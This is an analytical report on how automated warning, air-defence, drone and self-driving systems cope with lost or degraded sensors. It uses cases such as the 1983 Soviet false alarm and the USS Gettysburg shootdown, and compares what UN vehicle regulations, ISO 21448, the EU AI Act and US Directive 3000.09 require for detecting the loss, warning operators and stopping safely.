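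The training data also limit what the test can show. No public dataset records the same attacks in both network traffic and email, so Doppalapudi took events from separate datasets and paired them if they were close in time and similar in type. Experts checked only 500 pairs. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of losing one half of an artificial pair.

Unlike the drone detector, this system sets its input weights using information about which inputs are available. Showing analysts that information would be simple, but the tests measured only how well the system classified events, not whether anyone would learn that an input was missing.

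### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled an attack from the United States, first with one intercontinental missile and then with four more. The system's control centre was at Serpukhov-15, southwest of Moscow, according to the British policy institute Chatham House. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to report an attack to his commanders.

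The missing input was confirmation from a different kind of sensor. Ground radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so in the first minutes it would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real. The lack of detections became evidence against an attack only once missiles should have risen into view. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that the radar still showed nothing unusual by then.

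In a BBC interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Petrov recalled that another group of operators watching the American missile forces told him they had registered no launches. But Soviet procedure treated them as only a support service, so their report carried little weight even though they were best placed to contradict the computer. Petrov's main reason for doubt was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new.

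His doubt about the small number of missiles fits a later assessment of the equipment. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) concludes that the system could apparently detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches. A report of five missiles was therefore the kind of output to trust least.

During the 1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm, the satellites were still operating but mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches, according to Surf Wiki's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*. Soviet engineers had tried to prevent such errors by pointing the satellites at the edge of the Earth, where natural features were less likely to look like missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The system later cross-checked its detections against a satellite in a different orbit.

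The Petrov case shows that a display can show a wrong result with high confidence while every component appears to work, and that a person can catch the error by using knowledge the computer lacks. These lessons don't depend on the popular claim that Petrov saved the world, which a 2022 post listed in the *Blog archive* of Russian strategic nuclear forces questions.

An earlier American false alarm originated downstream of the sensors. PBS reports that a failed computer chip caused warning displays to show random numbers of attacking missiles. A committee checked the raw sensor data and found that nobody had launched any. Because the sensor data can be correct even when the displays are wrong, a warning centre needs a way to read the sensors directly, without the software that normally summarises them.

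A blank display also means different things in different systems. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that the United States and Russia both wanted few false alarms, but that the United States prioritized global coverage while Russia designed its satellites for a more limited task. If the satellites do not watch an area, the absence of a warning is not evidence that the area is quiet.

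Russia's satellite coverage appears to be shrinking. Post titles in the blog archive put the number of working satellites at four in January 2024 and apparently three in March 2025. In December 2025, one title described the space segment as "not in good shape", though another, four days later, said the satellites might not be dead yet. Without satellites, radar would give the first sign of an attack, minutes later than satellites would, and there would be no second kind of sensor to check it against.

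### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, having mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night. The cruiser's first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

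TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) both describe the Navy's 152-page investigation, which found several inputs missing or degraded. The IFF system had failed intermittently throughout the deployment, sometimes displaying old replies and sometimes not matching replies to the tracks from other ships. If a jet flies at 200 metres per second and its reply appears ten seconds late, for example, the reply lies 2 kilometres behind the jet's radar position, and the screen may show an aircraft without a reply.

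Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had degraded over several weeks and had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

The display labelled the jets "unknown". According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators had just come on shift and did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. An operator who holds both beliefs has good reason to regard an approaching aircraft that sends no IFF reply as a threat.

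Lost data were only one of several causes.

| Kind of cause | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Lost or degraded data | Faults in IFF and Link 16, reduced radar coverage, a radar aircraft with problems |
| Software | IFF errors in the ship's combat system that also affected other ships |
| Procedure | An air-defence plan that not every unit received; equipment faults not reported up the chain; cease-fire calls that the crew ignored or did not hear |
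| Training | The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days |
| Command | A commander with a poor grasp of the situation, whose team could not help him regain it |

The data loss explains why the jets appeared as unknown, but not why the crew then treated them as missiles. The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the commander, and The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Even so, working IFF would probably have prevented the mistake, and a clear notice that IFF was down might have too.

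The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), instead lists a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (colleagues willing to speak up), and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Navy has nevertheless spent over $55 million since the incident to correct faults in the combat system, and has started 15 training initiatives.

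A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but Air Force Times reports that the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes.

### Cases with less evidence

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the shootdown to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting them down and that an investigation was under way.

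Commentators offered explanations before there were any findings. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) blames degraded IFF and automated engagement by overloaded crews. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether the fault lay with the aircraft sending the identification signal or with those receiving it. That is the right question, since both faults look the same on the defender's screen. However, neither article is evidence that a sensor failed or that AI was involved.

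In Denmark, soldiers guarding Ukrainian pilots fired at a supposed drone on 28 September 2025. The army first said that the object had flown at 150 to 200 metres, about ten minutes after an airliner had passed at 2,800 metres. Witnesses disputed the timing. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, which relays the news agency AFP, the army admitted in a revised report that the soldiers had fired earlier than it had stated, and that it could not rule out that they fired while the airliner was passing. The article's headline goes further, suggesting that the army tried to shoot down the airliner.

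Nobody has reported a failed sensor in the Danish case. If the soldiers did mistake the airliner for a drone, one possible reason is that the eye judges direction well but distance poorly. From below, an airliner with a 35-metre wingspan at 2,800 metres looks as wide as a 2.2-metre drone at 175 metres. A person who expects drones may assume the shorter distance without noticing, much as software fills in a missing value with a default.

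The attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 shows the danger of missing a real threat. Hamas disabled cameras, communication equipment and remotely controlled guns along the Gaza border, partly with explosives dropped from drones. A monitoring system should raise its estimated probability of an attack when several neighbouring sensors go offline together, as the earlier calculations on outages showed. But sensor loss cannot explain why Israel was unprepared, because Israel had made its decisions about intelligence and troop numbers before the first camera failed.

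### Weighing a false alarm against a missed attack

Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, which failed to defend itself, and 37 sailors died. Norsk Luftvern calls this the mirror image of friendly fire.

Crews shoot when they are uncertain partly because a missile that gets through can kill far more people than a mistaken shot. Suppose the missile would kill 37 people, and shooting down a friendly jet would kill its crew of two. Counting only lives, and assuming that every shot hits, a commander should fire if the aircraft has more than about a 5 percent chance of being hostile. If other defences would stop nine in ten of the missiles left to them, each of those missiles would kill 3.7 people on average, and the threshold would rise to 35 percent.

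In the IFF example, the estimated probability that a contact is hostile should be 5 percent when the ship's receiver is dead. That is borderline for firing if the ship has no other defences and far below the threshold if it does. Software that does not register the fault calculates 84 percent, which is high enough that the commander would fire in either case.

Operators usually have options besides firing or doing nothing. If the aircraft is 90 seconds away and a radio call takes 15, calling first still leaves 75 seconds to act and may establish whether the aircraft is hostile. The case for waiting is much stronger in nuclear warning, because a mistaken retaliation could kill millions, but a country that fears losing its missiles on the ground has an incentive to decide fast.

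### Jamming and automated targeting

Many armed drones send video to an operator by radio and wait for commands. Jamming the link removes the operator from the decision, just as losing a sensor removes a measurement. Designers can program the drone to turn back, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or select a target with its own software. If the drone turns back, the enemy can stop an attack by jamming the link, so armed forces have an incentive to choose one of the other two options. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that keep following a chosen target after the link fails.

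Supporters of automation argue that software needs no radio link and reacts faster than a person, which matters most when many missiles arrive together. The Gettysburg case partly supports them. People decided to fire, and a program that tracked the condition of the IFF system could have warned them that a missing reply was weak evidence of a threat.

Opponents answer that jamming removes the human check when the sensors are least reliable. Interference that blocks the radio link may also block satellite navigation, leaving the drone with little more than its camera and nothing to check it against. If the camera's software then mistakes a bus for a military lorry, no human is watching to catch the error. Chatham House finds that the nuclear incidents it studied share a reliance on human gatekeepers.

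Much of this dispute depends on whether the person knows something the software does not. Petrov had his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin and a reason to distrust the satellites. The operators on the Gettysburg relied on their displays without knowing that data was missing, so their judgement added little protection. A person who only confirms what the screen shows slows the decision without making it safer. The risk also depends on which step the software takes over. Automatic detection of sensor faults carries little risk because a mistaken warning can prompt another check, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken attack.

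The drone's default also matters when the link fails. Jamming stops the attack if the drone needs approval for each one. But if the drone attacks unless someone objects, jamming blocks the objection, and the software may treat the silence as consent. Having an operator choose the target in advance avoids this problem only briefly, because the situation can change after the link is lost. If that happens a minute before impact, the operator's approval is a minute old when the drone strikes, and a school bus may have stopped beside the target in that time.

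## What safety rules require when a sensor is lost

A fail-safe car responds to a fault by ending its trip and stopping, but it must remain fail-operational until it stops because it still has to steer and brake.

Regulators approve an automated driving system only for a stated set of conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. The domain might cover motorways in daylight and light rain. If the manufacturer leaves out dense fog, the system doesn't have to be able to drive in it but must still recognise it, because a car can enter a fog bank at full speed. If the domain ends where visibility falls below 100 metres, the car needs a reliable way to measure visibility.

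A car that cannot finish its trip has to reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Its examples of causes include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, leaving the approved conditions, and a driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The previous version, from five months earlier, described a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. The newer wording is easier to justify for a car that stops in a motorway lane, because it only requires the risk to be reduced.

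Two international standards cover sensor problems. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken connector. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers sensors that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing low sun. Under ISO 21448, engineers list the conditions that could lead to harm, improve the design or restrict its use, and then test it, including for dangerous conditions they had not thought of. The manufacturer sets and must justify its own acceptance criteria, so the standard gives no general deadline for detecting glare or warning the driver. The division is awkward in practice because the same monitor has to detect both fog and an ageing laser, which fall under different standards.

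### Automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive the vehicle within a motorway lane while the driver stays ready to take over. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. According to *UN R157* (2021), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

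The introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, makes the system responsible for managing "all situations including failures". The original text sets out four steps for responding to a lost sensor.

1. The system checks itself for failures and confirms its performance at all times (paragraph 5.1.6). It must also have a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten its sensors' range, such as fog, and compensating for them (7.1.3).
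2. When it detects a failure that affects its operation, it immediately issues a transition demand, which is a signal telling the driver to take over (5.4.2.3). It must make the signal more urgent within 4 seconds (5.4.3.2). On-board displays that the driver was using for other activities switch off.
3. The system keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it may start a minimum risk manoeuvre 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest, or immediately after a severe failure (5.4.4.1).
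4. The car slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and stops (5.5.1).

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and another 160 metres while braking. If a camera fails, the system may have to keep the car in its lane and detect obstacles with the remaining sensors for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre. A severe failure may leave too little information for that, and the regulation allows for the system no longer meeting its requirements in that case.

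The 4- and 10-second periods start at the transition demand, which follows detection, so neither limits how long the system may take to notice the loss. A system could take a minute to recognise a muddy camera and still issue its demand immediately upon detection. A regulator could object to that delay under the general duty to confirm performance at all times, but that duty sets no time limit for detection. In satellite navigation, the six-second time to alert starts when the position becomes hazardously misleading, so it includes the time taken to detect the problem.

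Weather can also trigger a transition demand. A draft Indian standard from ARAI, an automotive research association, lists "inclement weather" among the unplanned events that call for one. It treats such events as very likely, so a manufacturer could not dismiss fog as too rare to plan for.

For systems limited to 60 km/h, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to declare a forward sensor range of at least 46 metres, which testers check on a track. Braking from that speed at 4 metres per second squared takes about 35 metres, which leaves 11 metres, or 0.7 seconds, for the system to react. If fog cut the range to 30 metres, the car would have to slow to about 47 km/h to keep the same reaction time, a calculation the regulation leaves to the manufacturer.

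The approval authority also simulates component failures, one at a time. This covers a fault such as a loose connector, but not snow that blinds the camera and the LiDAR together.

Systems such as Tesla's FSD, which NHTSA is investigating, belong to a different category because the driver must supervise them at all times. A separate UN regulation, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, covers such driver assistance and treats it as partial automation.

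### The UN's newer rules on automated driving

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security supplier AUTOCRYPT, the rules come in two texts with the same technical requirements. Countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals use UN Regulation 185, while others, including the United States, work from Global Technical Regulation 26. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), after a vote for a global technical regulation, each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot.

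In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. But under the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

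Both texts depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. The co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Both texts use a competent human driver as the benchmark.

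A manufacturer therefore has to convince an assessor that its car will detect a blinded camera early enough. This approach makes sense because the rules cover both motorway driving and slow city taxis, and one time limit would suit neither. But two assessors may accept different detection times, and outsiders will find those times hard to compare.

#### Where and how the car stops

The new rules determine when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how or where, according to proposed text for their official guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposal, the car should stop completely and apply the parking brake. It could do so in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space. These options differ greatly in risk, and a car that has lost its sensors may only be able to stop in its lane.

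SAE, an engineering association, proposed guidance that a car leaving its approved conditions must aim to stop in a safe location, whether or not it has a person ready to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). However, in another proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. On SAE's reading, a manufacturer must report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place or gets into a conflict with other traffic on the way. The manufacturer would therefore not have to report a car that loses its LiDAR and stops just beyond a blind bend.

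By October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council were already proposing changes, according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs. They want warnings to reach the user through more than one sense and to escalate if the user does not re-engage. They also want the car to go straight to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a handover. This would help in sudden fog, where a car could travel farther during a 10-second handover than it can see ahead.

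The United Kingdom found that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. A requirement to detect a degraded sensor does little good if nobody checks that cars meet it. The United Kingdom also suggested considering rules for when a car's expected remote support does not arrive, which could happen if someone jams the radio link. A broader guidance document followed in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers driving in failure situations and how manufacturers can show that they meet the requirements.

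For monitoring in service, the European Commission tested possible warning signs on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But a car that has failed to detect the vehicle ahead has no distance to record, so this measure could miss the cases in which a sensor degraded unnoticed. An independent recording of the scene would help.

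Rules in the EU and the US are still changing too. In March 2026, the European Commission amended the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, 2026). NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving and will take comments until July 2027. A draft from the California DMV (2025), which licenses automated cars in that state, would require a person serving as the fallback to respond to requests to intervene and to "evident" system failures. The word "evident" matters because a person can't respond to a failure they can't notice from the car or the road.

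### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as safety components in the management of road traffic (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the paragraph does not require a backup.

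Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. A single overall figure can hide the effect of losing a sensor, so a buyer would be wise to also ask for the accuracy with each sensor missing in turn. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to detect and deal with anomalies, but it sets no time limit for a warning.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

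The Act does not directly govern most of the machines discussed so far. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not apply to an air-defence system that loses its IFF receiver. Article 2(2) leaves cars and civil aircraft mainly to their own approval laws, so Article 15 does not bind a carmaker directly.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

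US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines failure to include degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as ordinary malfunctions. It requires developers to make weapons robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. This is a more demanding test of sensor loss than a corruption benchmark, whose faults follow a fixed rule. It is also harder to determine a clear pass or fail, because the result depends on how inventive the testers playing the enemy are.

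The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives feedback on the system's status. The USS Gettysburg lacked this feedback for IFF and Link 16. A designer who read "system" narrowly could monitor the missile and its launcher thoroughly but leave out those inputs.

If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost its radio link could not select new targets itself, but it could still engage those an operator had already selected. This permits what drones in Ukraine do when they continue towards a chosen target.

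Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts certain operator-supervised defensive systems from this approval, such as those that protect ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. Crews of these systems have the least time to notice a missing input, so they depend more on the testing and status displays that the directive still requires.

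### Detection, warning, time and proof

The table compares what the texts require when a sensor is lost.

| Text | Must the system detect the loss? | Whom must it tell? | Within what time? | What counts as proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The manufacturer must address known sensor limits | Depends on the design | The manufacturer decides | Analysis and tests against the manufacturer's criteria |
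| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, through self-checks and a strategy for poor conditions | The driver | Immediately after detection; more urgently within 4 seconds | Track tests, simulated faults and an audit |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, where a fault or leaving the approved conditions requires a stop | The person acting as fallback, if there is one | Depends on the time available for a handover | A safety case, tests and monitoring in service |
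| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | The people overseeing it must be able to detect anomalies | Those people | No number | Accuracy stated in the instructions; evidence of resilience |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Through feedback on the system's status | The operator | No number | Realistic tests against countermeasures |

Only Regulation 157 sets numbers for the warning and the stop, and none of the five rules limits the time between losing a sensor and detecting the loss. One reason is that many losses have no clear start, such as when mud builds up on a lens over several minutes or fog gradually thickens. Regulators could already set a limit for losses that start at a definite moment, such as a disconnected cable or a jammed receiver. For fog, a test could start timing when visibility in a fog chamber drops below the lowest value for which the manufacturer has approval.
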